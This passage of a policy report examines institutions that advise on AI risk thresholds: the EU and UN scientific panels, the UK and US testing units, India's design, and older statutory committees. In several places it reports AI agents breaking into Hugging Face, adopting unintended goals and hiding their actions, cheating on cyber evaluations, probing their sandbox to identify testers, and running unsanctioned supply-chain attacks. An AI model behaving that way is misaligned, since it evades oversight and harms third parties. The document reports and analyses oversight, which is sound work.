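The panel started late. *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models' enforcement gap* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported in July 2025 that the Commission planned to rely on the panel's alerts from the following month. The rules for general-purpose models were about to apply, but the Commission would not get its full investigative powers until August 2026, and the alerts were meant to help during the year in between. Applications to join the panel were still open when the article appeared. The Commission announced the members on 1 June 2026, ten months into that gap (European Commission, *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*, 2026).

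The AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August and sent its first legally binding information requests on 29 August, according to Mondaq. In one group of requests, it asked developers of general-purpose models about security, outside evaluations and how they monitor their models after release. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, later confirmed that OpenAI and Anthropic were among the recipients, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic* (2026).

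By then the main worry was loss of control. Over the summer, AI agents that OpenAI was testing had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models, and Anthropic had reported similar events. The panel held a special meeting with Virkkunen on 9 October to discuss these incidents. They also discussed how well people can monitor models, and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build more capable successors.

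The panel then contributed questions to a second set of information requests, which the AI Office sent to OpenAI and Anthropic in early November. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* summarises the requests, which covered every case in which a model had breached containment, whether the EU was affected, and what the companies had since changed in their risk assessments and safety practices. The summary doesn't specify which questions came from the panel.

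According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), Virkkunen told reporters that the companies had reported incidents but that the Commission had no overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that the companies themselves sometimes don't know what their agents are doing. Both remarks point to a limit of the alert system. An alert is most useful when the panel knows something the Commission doesn't, but academics without access to developers' systems will often hear about an incident no sooner than journalists do.

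On 23 November the panel met in person for the first time. The AI Office told members where it wanted scientific help and invited them to suggest topics. In the afternoon they worked out the scope of the panel's first work in five areas:

- evaluations
- cyber risk
- harmful manipulation and socio-technical risks
- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks
- loss of control.

Neither the Commission's account of this meeting nor its page about the panel mentions a qualified alert or a published opinion. After six months, this is not strong evidence that the panel is failing. An alert about Hugging Face would have given the Commission little new information, and the panel influenced what the regulator asked the companies. But nobody has yet seen how the Office would respond to an unwelcome warning.

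### The UN panel

The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) created the UN panel in August 2025. The resolution requires one co-chair from a developed country and one from a developing country. The co-chairs are Bengio, from Canada, and the journalist Maria Ressa, from the Philippines.

The UN panel has 40 members. UN Secretary-General António Guterres said in *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members* that they were chosen from more than 2,600 candidates. Two UN agencies and the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies reviewed the candidates, and the General Assembly appointed the members by vote in February 2026. They serve for three years in a personal capacity. Unlike the EU panel, the UN panel has members from the private sector and government, as Minkara notes on a UN information page.

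The US objected. According to the Philippine newspaper Inquirer, a US official said Washington would not "cede authority over AI to international bodies" that authoritarian regimes might influence, and complained about the "nontransparent way" of choosing the panel.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* appeared on 1 July 2026, a few days before governments met in Geneva for the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance. It covers seven broad domains, from the science of AI to the economy, security and human rights. Its central warning is that safeguards can't keep up with AI's growing capabilities. It also says that policymakers need scientific evidence, but that it may be too late to act by the time the evidence is clear, which is a dilemma for anyone who sets thresholds. Ressa told reporters that the panel had included only findings with broad scientific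 consensus, according to The National's *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation* (2026).

The next annual report is due for the second Global Dialogue, in May 2027. Between annual reports, the panel can publish short briefs, and it released the first, on the Hugging Face break-in, on 21 September. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) lists three conditions that researchers had long considered necessary for loss of control: a goal that people didn't intend, the capability to pursue it, and an environment that allows it. The panel found that all three had come together in a real system.

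The brief attributes the incident partly to neglected cybersecurity. The panel's greater concern is that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they did. The panel separates what the incident showed from what more capable agents might do later. It doesn't predict a severe loss of control, but it doesn't treat its uncertainty about one as reassuring either. Grounding requires advisers to state their uncertainty, and the brief is a good example of this.

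The brief sets no threshold, and the panel's mandate bars it from telling governments what to do. On the day the brief appeared, Guterres noted a call for governments to explore a new international institution that could convene them "when capability thresholds are crossed", dpa-AFX reported. Someone other than the panel would have to set those thresholds and decide how much risk they allow.

### The dispute over the UN panel's independence

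A week after the July report, five researchers at Umeå University in Sweden argued that the panel had not shown that it was independent. Their paper, *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026), covers independence from both governments and industry.

Governments appointed the members, and the diplomatic calendar determines when the panel reports. Tucker and colleagues also asked whether governments could change the findings. They pointed to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), where governments approve the summary for policymakers line by line.

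The report names its funders: Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private fund founded with technology wealth. It doesn't give the amounts or any conditions, and it includes no declarations of the panel members' interests. Tucker and colleagues stressed that none of this is evidence that anyone has captured the panel, but they want the details published so that outsiders can check.

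They also had two complaints about method. The panel is supposed to document both agreement and disagreement among scientists, but the report presents a broad consensus and only notes that "no member endorses every point". The report also warns that developers carry out many of the safety assessments of their own systems, yet it relies heavily on evidence from developers and people close to them.

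Tucker and colleagues made five proposals:

1. Publish how the panel weighs evidence, chooses priorities and decides when members disagree.
2. Publish records of its deliberations and its answers to expert comments.
3. Present competing views where there is no consensus, with a stated level of confidence for each.
4. Publish members' interests and full details of funding, and set up a committee that can remove members from work where they have a conflict.
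5. Pool the funding so that no donor can be linked to a particular output, and separate the scientific work from the secretariat, which sits in a UN office with its own policy aims.

The closest thing to a reply is in the September press release, which states that the secretariat doesn't direct the panel's scientific work and that the UN doesn't review or approve the findings. If so, governments can't edit the panel's work as they can the IPCC's summary. That answers the most serious question about governments, but not the questions about money, members' interests or disagreement within the panel.

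The complaint about developers' evidence probably matters most for thresholds. Even a panel of fully independent members can reflect a company's bias if the company ran the only tests. The best remedy is better evidence. Until it exists, a panel can at least mark which findings rest on a developer's own tests.

The demand for individual declarations is easy to meet, since the EU panel already publishes them. Bengio belongs to both panels, and his declaration is in the EU's files but not in the UN panel's July report.

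Bradley McNeil (2026), in *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration, But UN's Vision Entrenches It*, agreed that the panel's claims to independence need more support, but he also doubted that its subject is purely scientific. How a country should attract investment or build computing capacity is partly a political question, and so is what counts as an opportunity or a risk. Disclosing members' finances wouldn't change that. The panel could label the points where its conclusions depend on a policy choice, as the Red Book committee asked chemical assessors to do.

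### The Oxford design

Before the UN had settled on a structure, three scholars linked to Oxford proposed placing a council of 40 member states above an expert committee of 15 to 20 people (Morse, Trager and Lall, 2025, *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*). The General Assembly would elect the states for three-year terms, with room for the countries that have the most advanced AI.

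The experts could not have current ties to industry or government. They would meet monthly, oversee four working groups and draft an annual report that included every credible position. The working group on capabilities and risks could define risk and suggest possible thresholds. This would have given scientists an explicit role in proposing thresholds, which they do not have on the UN's actual panel.

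The council would approve the experts' appointments and the final report. It would have two ways to respond to the text:

- Any single state could add a footnote that recorded its dissent.
- Two-thirds of the council could change the wording.

If all 40 states voted, changing the experts' draft would require 27 votes, so 14 states could prevent any change. But the final report would also need a two-thirds majority, so the same 14 states could block it altogether. Morse and colleagues accepted some political influence because they expected governments to take a report more seriously if they had helped to approve it. They also thought two-thirds voting would be faster than the IPCC's search for consensus, which matters for an annual report.

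The footnotes are better than the amendments because they leave the experts' findings intact and force a government to object under its own name. Once the text is amended, a reader of the final report can't tell whether a sentence came from the scientists or from 27 governments. Publishing the experts' draft beside the final text would solve much of this problem. A cleaner arrangement would let the council adopt, change or reject a proposed threshold but never edit the study behind it.

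The UN instead appointed a single panel of 40 individuals, without a council of states, and gave governments a separate place to respond, the Global Dialogue. This protects the findings better, but it also leaves governments freer to ignore them.

### How well part-time panels work

The clearest advantage of a part-time panel is its breadth of expertise. Setting a threshold for biological or cyber risk draws on knowledge of weapons, software, statistics, law and criminal behaviour, and few offices could employ specialists in all of them. The EU panel's 60 members cover most of these fields. But a single task may go to a rapporteur and two contributors, so the breadth helps only if the other members read and criticise the work.

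Both panels also have a decent claim to legitimacy. The EU panel includes someone from every EU country, and the General Assembly voted on the UN panel's members. But governments secured that national representation only through quotas, and the US remains unpersuaded by the UN vote. That is a serious gap for a world panel, since companies in the US and China develop almost all the leading general-purpose models.

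The panels' record on speed is mixed. The EU took nearly a year to go from calling for candidates to appointing its panel, which first met in person almost six months later. Once a panel exists, it can be fairly quick: the UN panel published its brief on the Hugging Face break-in about two months after it happened. An EU alert that depends on a developer's documents would be slower. The AI Office can take two weeks to handle the information request and another two to handle the alert. Between those steps, the developer has to answer, and the panel members have to study the material, write the alert and vote.

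The main weakness of part-time panels is limited working time. The EU regulation calls for "the necessary effort" from members but sets no minimum number of days. If, hypothetically, each of the 60 members worked one day a month, the panel would have about as much working time as three full-time employees. Zenner saw this problem before the members were appointed. He wanted people in their twenties and thirties who would do the work themselves, and credited much of the success of the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models to vice-chairs who put in countless hours.

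Neither panel has its own access to models. According to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*, the Commission was still in talks with Anthropic about Mythos in May 2026, when the British AI Security Institute had already tested it. The Commission has since gained the power to order evaluations, so the EU panel's members could now get access, but only if the Commission invites them. The UN panel has to rely on what others publish or choose to share. In September Guterres encouraged experts from AI companies and safety institutes to engage with it.

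A panel is therefore better suited to estimating some parts of a threshold than others. In the worked example above, estimating the number of serious attempts (N) and the attackers' starting chance of success (p0) takes knowledge spread across many fields, which a panel is well suited to combining. Measuring the factor by which a model multiplies that chance (u) takes trials, equipment and weeks of staff time. Part-time experts can criticise a trial's design and check its conclusions, but somebody else has to run it.

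## Standing technical units: the UK, the US and India

An uplift trial needs people to design it, somewhere safe to run it and access to the model, preferably before release. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which the government founded in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, is the oldest standing unit that does this work for advanced AI. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* said the institute's mission was to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI. The US set up its own institute soon afterwards and India announced one in January 2025, but none of the three can stop a company from releasing a model.

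### What permanent staff can do

Permanent staff can build tests and keep improving them. AISI released Inspect, its software for running evaluations, in 2024. It has since built a benchmark that measures whether AI agents can break out of the sealed environments they run in, and two simulated computer networks on which it tested how well seven models could carry out long attacks. By June 2026, AISI had spent two years working on the equipment behind its evaluations. It then published parts of this work as a playbook for other testers.

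Tests also go out of date. In July 2026 AISI reported that models had cheated in all its cyber evaluations. It also found that an agent's measured ability changes when testers raise the limit on the computation it may use. A model might therefore fall below a capability threshold only because testers stopped it too early.

Dangerous tests need secure facilities, which are hard to run even for a specialist unit. In April 2026 AISI described putting OpenClaw, an open-source agent, in a sandbox on its research platform. Despite the staff's precautions, the agent identified AISI by name, inferred the identity of one of the human operators and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research.

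A more serious incident followed during a routine cyber test, when AI agents took sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. AISI published a report on the incident and changed its security. It later investigated why Anthropic's model Mythos 5 had pursued a supply-chain attack, which reaches a target through software the target relies on. A unit that tests dangerous abilities can therefore cause harm itself, so someone outside the unit should also check its security.

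A unit with secure facilities and permanent staff can ask for more than the public version of a model. In 2025 AISI said that Anthropic and OpenAI had given it non-public tools and details of their safeguards. A government unit can also draw on secret intelligence. AISI argued in 2024 that state testers are uniquely able to build such information into evaluations of national security risks. In the worked example above, this intelligence could improve the estimates of how many groups attempt an attack (N) and how often they succeed without the model (p0), and the measurement of how much the model helps them (u).

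Permanent staff can also repeat a measurement. Through most of 2025, AISI found that leading open-weight models, which anyone can download, were 6 to 10 months behind the best closed models on cyber tasks. In mid-2026 it found that recent ones were 4 to 7 months behind. A single test couldn't have shown this change. A deciding council could use this kind of result to judge how long a restriction on closed models will be useful.

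A government unit's tests can give a very different picture of a model from its developer's tests. OpenAI's testers had found that GPT-6 Astra never attacked the infrastructure around a hard hacking task, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, often did. On 28 September 2026, AISI reported that in its simulations Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models. *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (The Next Web, 2026) gave the rates as 29.2% of runs for Astra and 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, with OpenAI's cyber classifiers switched off.

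Both results could be right, since the testers gave the models different opportunities to misbehave. But a council that had seen only OpenAI's result might have concluded that the problem had gone away. AISI's result came out more than three weeks after OpenAI began releasing the model, too late to inform public debate about the decision to release it.

### The UK's AI Security Institute

AISI has always been part of the government. For most of its existence it belonged to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, according to its website. In July 2026 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, took up a post split between a new business and science department and the Cabinet Office, which coordinates government work. IT之家's *英国将加强网络防御，AI 国务大臣呼吁人工智能企业加大安全保障力度*, a Chinese news report that draws on the government's website, lists AISI among his Cabinet Office responsibilities. This brings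 the institute closer to the centre of government but still leaves it under a minister.

AISI probably has between $80 million and $90 million a year. Transformer put its funding at almost six times the US centre's $15 million, while AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* put the US centre's $10 million at about an eighth of AISI's budget. That range is roughly consistent with an older figure in the Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* (2024), which reported a commitment of £400 million until the end of the decade, or about £67 million a year if spread evenly over six years.

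The institute had more than 30 technical researchers by May 2024. By mid-2026 it had more than three times as many staff as its US counterpart, according to Transformer. Hiring faces obstacles besides money. GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government* describes rigid promotion rules that frustrate staff, and long security checks that can keep experts who are new to Britain out of classified discussions. Both problems are worse for a unit that competes with AI companies for the same few people.

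#### Influence without regulatory power

AISI can't order a developer to hand over a model, fix a fault or delay a release. It relies on voluntary agreements, under which it had tested more than 30 models by December 2025. Developers act on some of its findings. According to IT之家, Parliament was told in April 2026 that AISI's work had led to changes in models before release. Transformer noted that OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities found by AISI but none found by the US centre.

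The institute also has influence inside government. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, advises the prime minister on AI, and in 2025 the government chose a former chief AI officer of the intelligence agency GCHQ to lead the institute. The UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* describes the institute's close work with the National Cyber Security Centre and defence scientists. In October 2026 Narayan gave the institute, the cyber centre and the department for digital matters the joint task of developing ways to contain incidents with AI agents, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*.

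This influence is hard to trace. An outsider can read that AISI found a fault and that the company fixed it. But if AISI told ministers that a model was too dangerous to release, nobody would have to publish the advice or, if the government ignored it, explain why.

On 12 October 2026 AISI set out its response to the growing number of incidents during AI development. Its *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) describes plans to work with developers and others on better technical practices, which could later inform formal standards. AISI said it is "not seeking to mandate requirements for frontier developers". On the same day Narayan was due to say that Britain can't rely entirely on technology companies to regulate themselves. If neither the companies nor AISI will set binding requirements, another part of government has to.

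Voluntary practices can still contain thresholds. For example, a practice might call for stronger isolation once a model in training can find serious software flaws. If a regulator later adopted the practice, the threshold that AISI and the developers had agreed on would become law. AISI should therefore publish the evidence for each threshold from the start and say who proposed it.

#### Losing access

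Voluntary access can also end because of a third party. In September 2026, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the British testers until the US government had tested them. Politico relied on two anonymous sources, one of them a senior US official, according to ANI's *Build machines that serve us*. In a letter, AISI confirmed only that Anthropic had said nobody outside the US had access to its Mythos 5.1 model.

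Infosecurity Magazine went further and wrote that the Trump administration had blocked access for all testers outside the US. British ministers have never confirmed a wider loss of access, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. On 12 October Narayan announced that AISI was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. But he said a country reliant on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

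A British law could make testing a condition of selling a model in Britain, which would give companies a strong reason to cooperate. It would help less if the US government forbade them to share a model. The institute's access therefore depends partly on diplomacy.

### The case for independence without regulatory power

In its paper, produced with people from industry, academia and civil society, the Tony Blair Institute argued that Britain should make AISI a statutory arm's-length body, which ministers would fund but not run day to day. The government was then drafting a bill that would reportedly have done this, but AISI still has no statute of its own.

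The Tony Blair Institute wanted AISI to be independent of ministers but also to stay out of regulation. Its main argument was that regulatory powers would undermine developers' trust. A developer can show a technical body an embarrassing weakness and get help fixing it, but if the same body could punish the developer, the company's lawyers would probably tell its engineers to share as little as possible. The Institute compared AISI with the National Physical Laboratory, which develops measurements without enforcing rules, and wanted AISI to concentrate on standards and methods rather than carry out every evaluation itself.

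The paper cites two British precedents. The National Data Guardian is legally independent of the health department and gives guidance on the use of health data, while a separate regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, can enforce the law. The paper treats the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation as a cautionary example because the government meant to make it independent but never did. The paper argues that this made the centre less effective, but gives little evidence.

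The paper's plan would let AISI share information with regulators so that they could hold developers to their safety commitments. This is hard to reconcile with the argument about trust, because a developer would know that anything it showed the testers might reach someone who could punish it. Rules on what AISI may share, and why, would reduce the problem, but a cautious company would still withhold some information.

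The National Data Guardian can also leave enforcement to an existing regulator. AISI has no such regulator for general-purpose models, which was the Ada Lovelace Institute's complaint. The best arrangement would probably give a regulator the power to demand access and leave the testing to AISI. AISI could then keep its working relationships with developers and turn to the regulator when a developer refused access.

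### CAISSI, a unit without legal protection

The US centre is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which belongs to the Commerce Department. It has had three names in three years. The Biden administration created it as the AI Safety Institute. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025, and it became CAISSI in 2026 after President Trump ordered agencies to use the term "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".

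The centre has carried out more than 40 evaluations, and its agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic date from the Biden administration. Transformer reported that many people consider its staff some of the best technical experts in Washington. In May 2026 the centre announced further agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. White House officials then told it to take the announcement down while they finished Executive Order 14409, according to a Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times, *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*.

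AP puts the centre's annual budget at $10 million, the amount Congress allocates each year. Transformer puts this year's total at $15 million because it adds half of a $10 million government loan. The centre is spending the loan over two years, so the extra funding is temporary.

#### Changes of director

In April 2026 the centre hired Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, as its director. The White House removed him four days later, and some officials linked this to the administration's feud with Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months. In November the centre still had no permanent director, and the head of NIST was filling in.

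No law protected Burns, so the White House didn't have to show that he had done anything wrong. A director who has seen a predecessor lose the job within four days has an obvious reason to avoid unwelcome findings, even if nobody asks them to change a report.

#### The export controls on Anthropic's models

The centre's small part in the 2026 export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable is the clearest example of its weakness. On paper, it was well placed to play a larger part because it belongs to the Commerce Department, which made the formal decision. Its staff had apparently tested the technology, and Fall reportedly received a briefing on what it could do.

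But the most influential people were outside the centre. Transformer described a struggle for influence among the president's advisers, including Chief of Staff Susie Wiles, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the former AI adviser David Sacks. Politico's list of officials in the early discussions included no one from the centre. Fall held technical meetings with Anthropic and the administration the following Monday. Later, Wiles and Bessent pressed the Commerce Department to work with Anthropic on restoring access.

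The centre also had only a marginal role when the administration first delayed and then approved OpenAI's GPT-5.6. These accounts depend heavily on unnamed sources, so they may understate what Fall said in private.

#### The end of published assessments

In June 2026, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and other officials told the centre to stop publishing its assessments of models while the government implemented the executive order. It could continue testing internally. AP reports that Congress began asking about the halt in August, though some later coverage gives the impression that publication stopped that month.

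The halt wasn't quite complete. AISI and the US centre jointly found that the Chinese model Kimi K3 trailed the leading closed US models on cyber tasks, in an assessment that AISI published in about late July. The US centre also still publishes guidance, and in October it helped write ten voluntary practices for handling incidents during AI training and testing, as ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* describes. But it no longer regularly publishes its own reports on individual models, which are the most useful part of its work for checking a threshold.

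Officials had said the halt would last while the order was being implemented. The White House finalised the order's testing framework in August, but in November AP was still reporting that the centre had stopped publishing its research. There may be good reasons to keep some results secret, such as when they include details that would help an attacker, but those reasons don't require silence about every model. A summary without the dangerous details would usually be enough.

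AP contrasts this with car safety, where government researchers crash cars, publish the data and set national standards, so buyers and manufacturers can see what the standards are based on. The centre now publishes less about its tests, just as OpenAI and Anthropic are promoting outside evaluators that they choose and whose access they can limit or end.

#### Reporting to the White House

The October 2026 plan to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House would have them report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, who runs the White House science office. Lutnick had invited both men to help manage the centre about six months earlier, Reuters reported, citing the news website The Information. Cairncross was therefore probably already involved in running the centre when he told it to stop publishing. In November AP reported, citing two former officials, that staff had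 recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

The two accounts differ on how formal the arrangement is. The White House's stated reason was poor coordination with the Commerce Department. The export-control episode gives that reason some support, because the experts were not in the building where the argument took place. Closer contact might at least get test results to the people making the decisions.

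The centre can brief the White House without taking orders from it. Its staff could attend meetings while the director kept control of the test methods, the conclusions and the decision to publish. Unless a law guarantees these protections, they will last only as long as the White House wants them to. Bills before Congress would give the centre a legal basis, and a precedent in finance shows what such a law can achieve.

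### The Office of Financial Research and its council

After the 2008 financial crisis, Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which created two bodies to look for dangers across the whole financial system. The Financial Stability Oversight Council brings together the heads of the main financial regulators and is chaired by the Treasury Secretary. The Office of Financial Research collects data and studies risks for the council. The office is the closest US precedent for a technical unit that serves a decision-making council.

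The council can place a nonbank financial company under Federal Reserve supervision if the company's distress could threaten US financial stability. This requires a two-thirds vote that includes the Treasury Secretary's. The office's director sits on the council but has no vote.

The law gives the office much more protection than either AI unit has:

| | AISI | CAISSI | Office of Financial Research |
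|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | No statute of its own | No statute of its own | Dodd-Frank Act |
| Director | Chosen by the government | Acting director since the last one resigned | Nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate for six years |
| Main funding | Government budget | Yearly allocation from Congress | Levy on large financial companies |
| Access to information | Voluntary agreements | Voluntary agreements | Power to demand data, with a subpoena if necessary |

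The director also reports to Congress every year, and no other official may require advance approval of that testimony. The office isn't fully independent, though, because it is part of the Treasury and its director must consult the Treasury Secretary on the budget. The secretary also chairs the council, and so has influence over both the study and the decision.

#### The 2013 asset-management study

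The council asked the office to study whether asset managers could endanger the financial system. The office's September 2013 report, *Asset Management and Financial Stability*, described several ways they could, such as many funds buying the same risky assets, or investors rushing to withdraw their money and forcing funds to sell. It also pointed to gaps in the data, especially on accounts that managers run for single large clients.

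The investment industry attacked the study's data and reasoning, and feared that the council would use it to justify supervising large asset managers. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates the industry and has a seat on the council, took the unusual step of inviting public comments on the study. In 2014 the council shifted its focus from individual asset managers to the industry's products and activities.

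The episode can be read as a lobby defeating an inconvenient study or as outside criticism correcting a weak one. Either way, separation had a practical benefit, because critics had a published document to challenge before the council decided anything. But the office could have avoided some of the trouble by agreeing the question and the data with the industry's regulator at the start, as the National Academies recommend for chemicals.

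#### The MetLife judgment

In December 2014 the council voted 9 to 1 to put the insurer MetLife under Federal Reserve supervision. The council's independent insurance expert cast the dissenting vote. MetLife sued, and in March 2016 Judge Rosemary Collyer overturned the decision.

Her main reasons concerned missing steps between the evidence and the decision:

- The council's own guidance had promised to assess how vulnerable a company was to financial distress. With MetLife, the council assumed the distress and looked only at what would follow, without admitting that it had changed its approach.
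- It hadn't properly estimated the losses that MetLife's failure would cause other companies, or shown how those losses would damage the wider system.
- It had refused to consider what the extra supervision would cost MetLife.

An AI council could make the same mistakes. In the worked example, it might estimate the damage from a successful attack but leave out how likely anyone is to attempt one and succeed. The judgment also shows that a well-protected technical unit doesn't guarantee a well-reasoned decision, because the council still has to use the evidence and follow its own rules.

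The government dropped its appeal in 2018, and by the end of the year the council had released the other three companies under this kind of supervision. In 2019 it promised to consider both the likelihood of distress and the costs of supervision in future cases. In 2023, under a different administration, it withdrew both promises. Whether to weigh costs is partly a political choice, so it isn't surprising that the policy changes with elections.

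#### The office since then

Legal protection has kept the office open but hasn't prevented it from being weakened. The first Trump administration cut its budget by about a quarter and its staff by about a third. Its second Senate-confirmed director left in 2022, and an acting director took over. In 2025 Republican senators tried to cut its funding through a budget bill, but the Senate's parliamentarian ruled that the provision didn't belong in the bill.

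The office has still done work that a voluntary body probably couldn't. In 2024 it required financial companies to start reporting daily on a part of the short-term loan market that was worth about $2 trillion and that regulators had barely been able to see. Neither AISI nor CAISI can demand similar reports from an AI company. The power to collect information may be the most valuable part of the Dodd-Frank design for an AI unit.

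### India's three-part design

In November 2025 India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology published its AI Governance Guidelines, which divide the work among three bodies:

- The AI Governance Group brings together ministries and regulators to set policy and coordinate its use. It comes closest to a deciding council.
- The Technology and Policy Expert Committee advises the group, much as an expert panel would.
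- The AI Safety Institute tests systems, studies risks and helps to develop standards.

On paper, this fills some of the gaps in the British and American arrangements. The institute can run trials that the committee has no time for, and the committee can supply knowledge of law, security or public policy that the institute lacks. Both have a clear audience in the governance group, whereas CAISI's staff had no assured audience in the White House.

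Much of the design was still a plan when the ministry published it. The government had announced the institute in January 2025 as a network of universities and other research organisations with a central hub. The guidelines proposed the governance group and the expert committee as new bodies. They relied mainly on existing laws and voluntary measures, so they gave the institute no new power to demand access to a model and didn't require the group to respond to the institute's advice.

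A network makes it easier to draw on researchers across a large country and to study problems that a test in London or Washington might miss, such as how safeguards work in Indian languages. It is less suited to examining unreleased models, since developers will hesitate to send their most sensitive technology to many universities. India would probably need one secure central laboratory for that work. Like Britain, it would also have to deal with the fact that most leading models come from companies in other countries.

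## Statutory committees whose advice must be answered

India's governance group can leave its safety institute's advice unanswered, and the EU's AI Office can close a qualified alert without giving reasons. Some older laws are stricter. They specify when the decision-maker must consult an expert committee, and often require it to give reasons for departing from the committee's advice.

Three committees have a legal position of this kind, though the duties differ a good deal:

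| | Reactor committee (US) | Clean Air Scientific Advisory Committee (US) | Climate Change Committee (UK) |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the law calls for advice | On every application to build or run a commercial reactor | At each five-yearly review of an air-quality limit | Before ministers set a five-year carbon budget |
| Who decides | Nuclear Regulatory Commission | Head of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) | A minister, with Parliament's approval |
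| What must follow the advice | The report joins the public record | EPA explains any important departure | The minister publishes reasons for a different budget |

The reactor committee advises on individual cases, so its equivalent for AI would help decide whether a particular model had crossed a threshold. The other two committees advise on the threshold itself.

### The reactor committee

In 1956 the US Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, asked its Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards about Fermi 1, a reactor planned near Detroit. The committee replied that there wasn't yet enough information to be confident the reactor could run safely. The Commission issued a construction permit anyway and kept the letter from the public. The following year Congress wrote the committee into law.

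Under *Title 42* of the U.S. Code, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which later took over the regulatory work, appoints up to 15 members to the committee for four-year terms. The members choose their own chair and receive a daily fee. Under the Code, the committee "shall review" each application to build or run a commercial reactor. Its report becomes part of the application's record and is public except for classified material. The NRC "may" also send the committee changes to existing permits and licences, but is not required to, according to the regulation reproduced by FindLaw.

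These provisions don't oblige the NRC to explain its decision when it licenses a reactor that the committee has criticised, though the agency's staff usually reply to the committee by custom. The law relies instead on the timing of the committee's review and the publication of its report, so the NRC can't skip the committee when a case is awkward, and opponents of a licence can read and use the report.

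Even this weaker duty would have helped CAISSI in the dispute over Anthropic's models. The Commerce Department would have had to get the centre's report before imposing export controls, and outsiders could have compared the report with the decision. But the NRC licenses few reactors, and each licence takes years. Fifteen part-time members couldn't study every new AI model in the same depth, so an AI law would need a filter, such as a compute threshold, to decide which models the committee reviewed.

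### The Climate Change Committee

The UK Parliament's *Climate Change Act 2008* (2008) obliges ministers to set carbon budgets, which limit the country's greenhouse gas emissions over five-year periods. The procedure has five steps:

1. The Climate Change Committee advises on the level of the budget.
2. The governments of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland have three months to give their views, as the official notes on the *Climate Change Act 2008* explain.
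3. The minister takes the advice and any views into account and lays a draft order before Parliament.
4. If the minister has chosen a different level from the committee's, he or she must publish the reasons at this point.
5. Parliament approves or rejects the order.

The duty in the fourth step comes from the part of the Act headed *Carbon target and budgeting*. Ministers must also give this explanation if they depart from the committee's advice when they alter a budget later or change the national target for 2050.

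Anyone can tell when this duty applies by comparing the minister's level with the committee's. The reasons are harder to police, because the Act sets no standard for them and lets the minister publish them however he or she thinks fit.

The Act also requires the committee to consider the economy, the public finances and fuel poverty alongside climate science. Its recommendation therefore includes choices that the Red Book committee would have left to politicians. A minister who disagrees may dispute the science or put more weight on household bills, and it is impossible to tell which from the level alone.

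Governments set the first six carbon budgets in line with the committee's advice, so the duty has barely been tested. This record could mean that the duty works, because ministers would rather accept a recommendation than defend a different one. It could also mean that the members recommend what they expect ministers to accept.

### CASAC and the ozone limit

US courts have tested the duty to give reasons much more thoroughly in disputes over air pollution. Congress created the Clean Air Scientific Advisory Committee (CASAC) in 1977. The head of EPA appoints its members, mostly from universities and private research institutes, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Air Quality Standards and Sound Science*. A larger panel of specialists usually joins the committee's seven members to study a particular pollutant.

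EPA must review its limits for common pollutants every five years. Each pollutant has a primary limit, which protects health, and a secondary limit, which protects plants, buildings and other things people value. When EPA proposes a new limit, and again when it issues the final rule, it must set out CASAC's advice and explain any important difference from it.

Ozone shows why the choice of a limit can't be purely scientific. Ground-level ozone is a pollutant that irritates the lungs, and scientists know of no concentration below which it is harmless, so every limit leaves some risk. Under the Clean Air Act, the head of EPA judges which limit is "requisite" to protect health with "an adequate margin of safety". The Supreme Court has read "requisite" to mean sufficient but no more than necessary.

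#### The 2008 limit

From 1997 the primary ozone limit was 0.08 parts per million (ppm), averaged over eight hours. In October 2006 CASAC's ozone panel of 23 scientists unanimously recommended a new limit between 0.060 and 0.070 ppm. In March 2007 CASAC wrote that "overwhelming scientific evidence" supported a limit no higher than 0.070 ppm.

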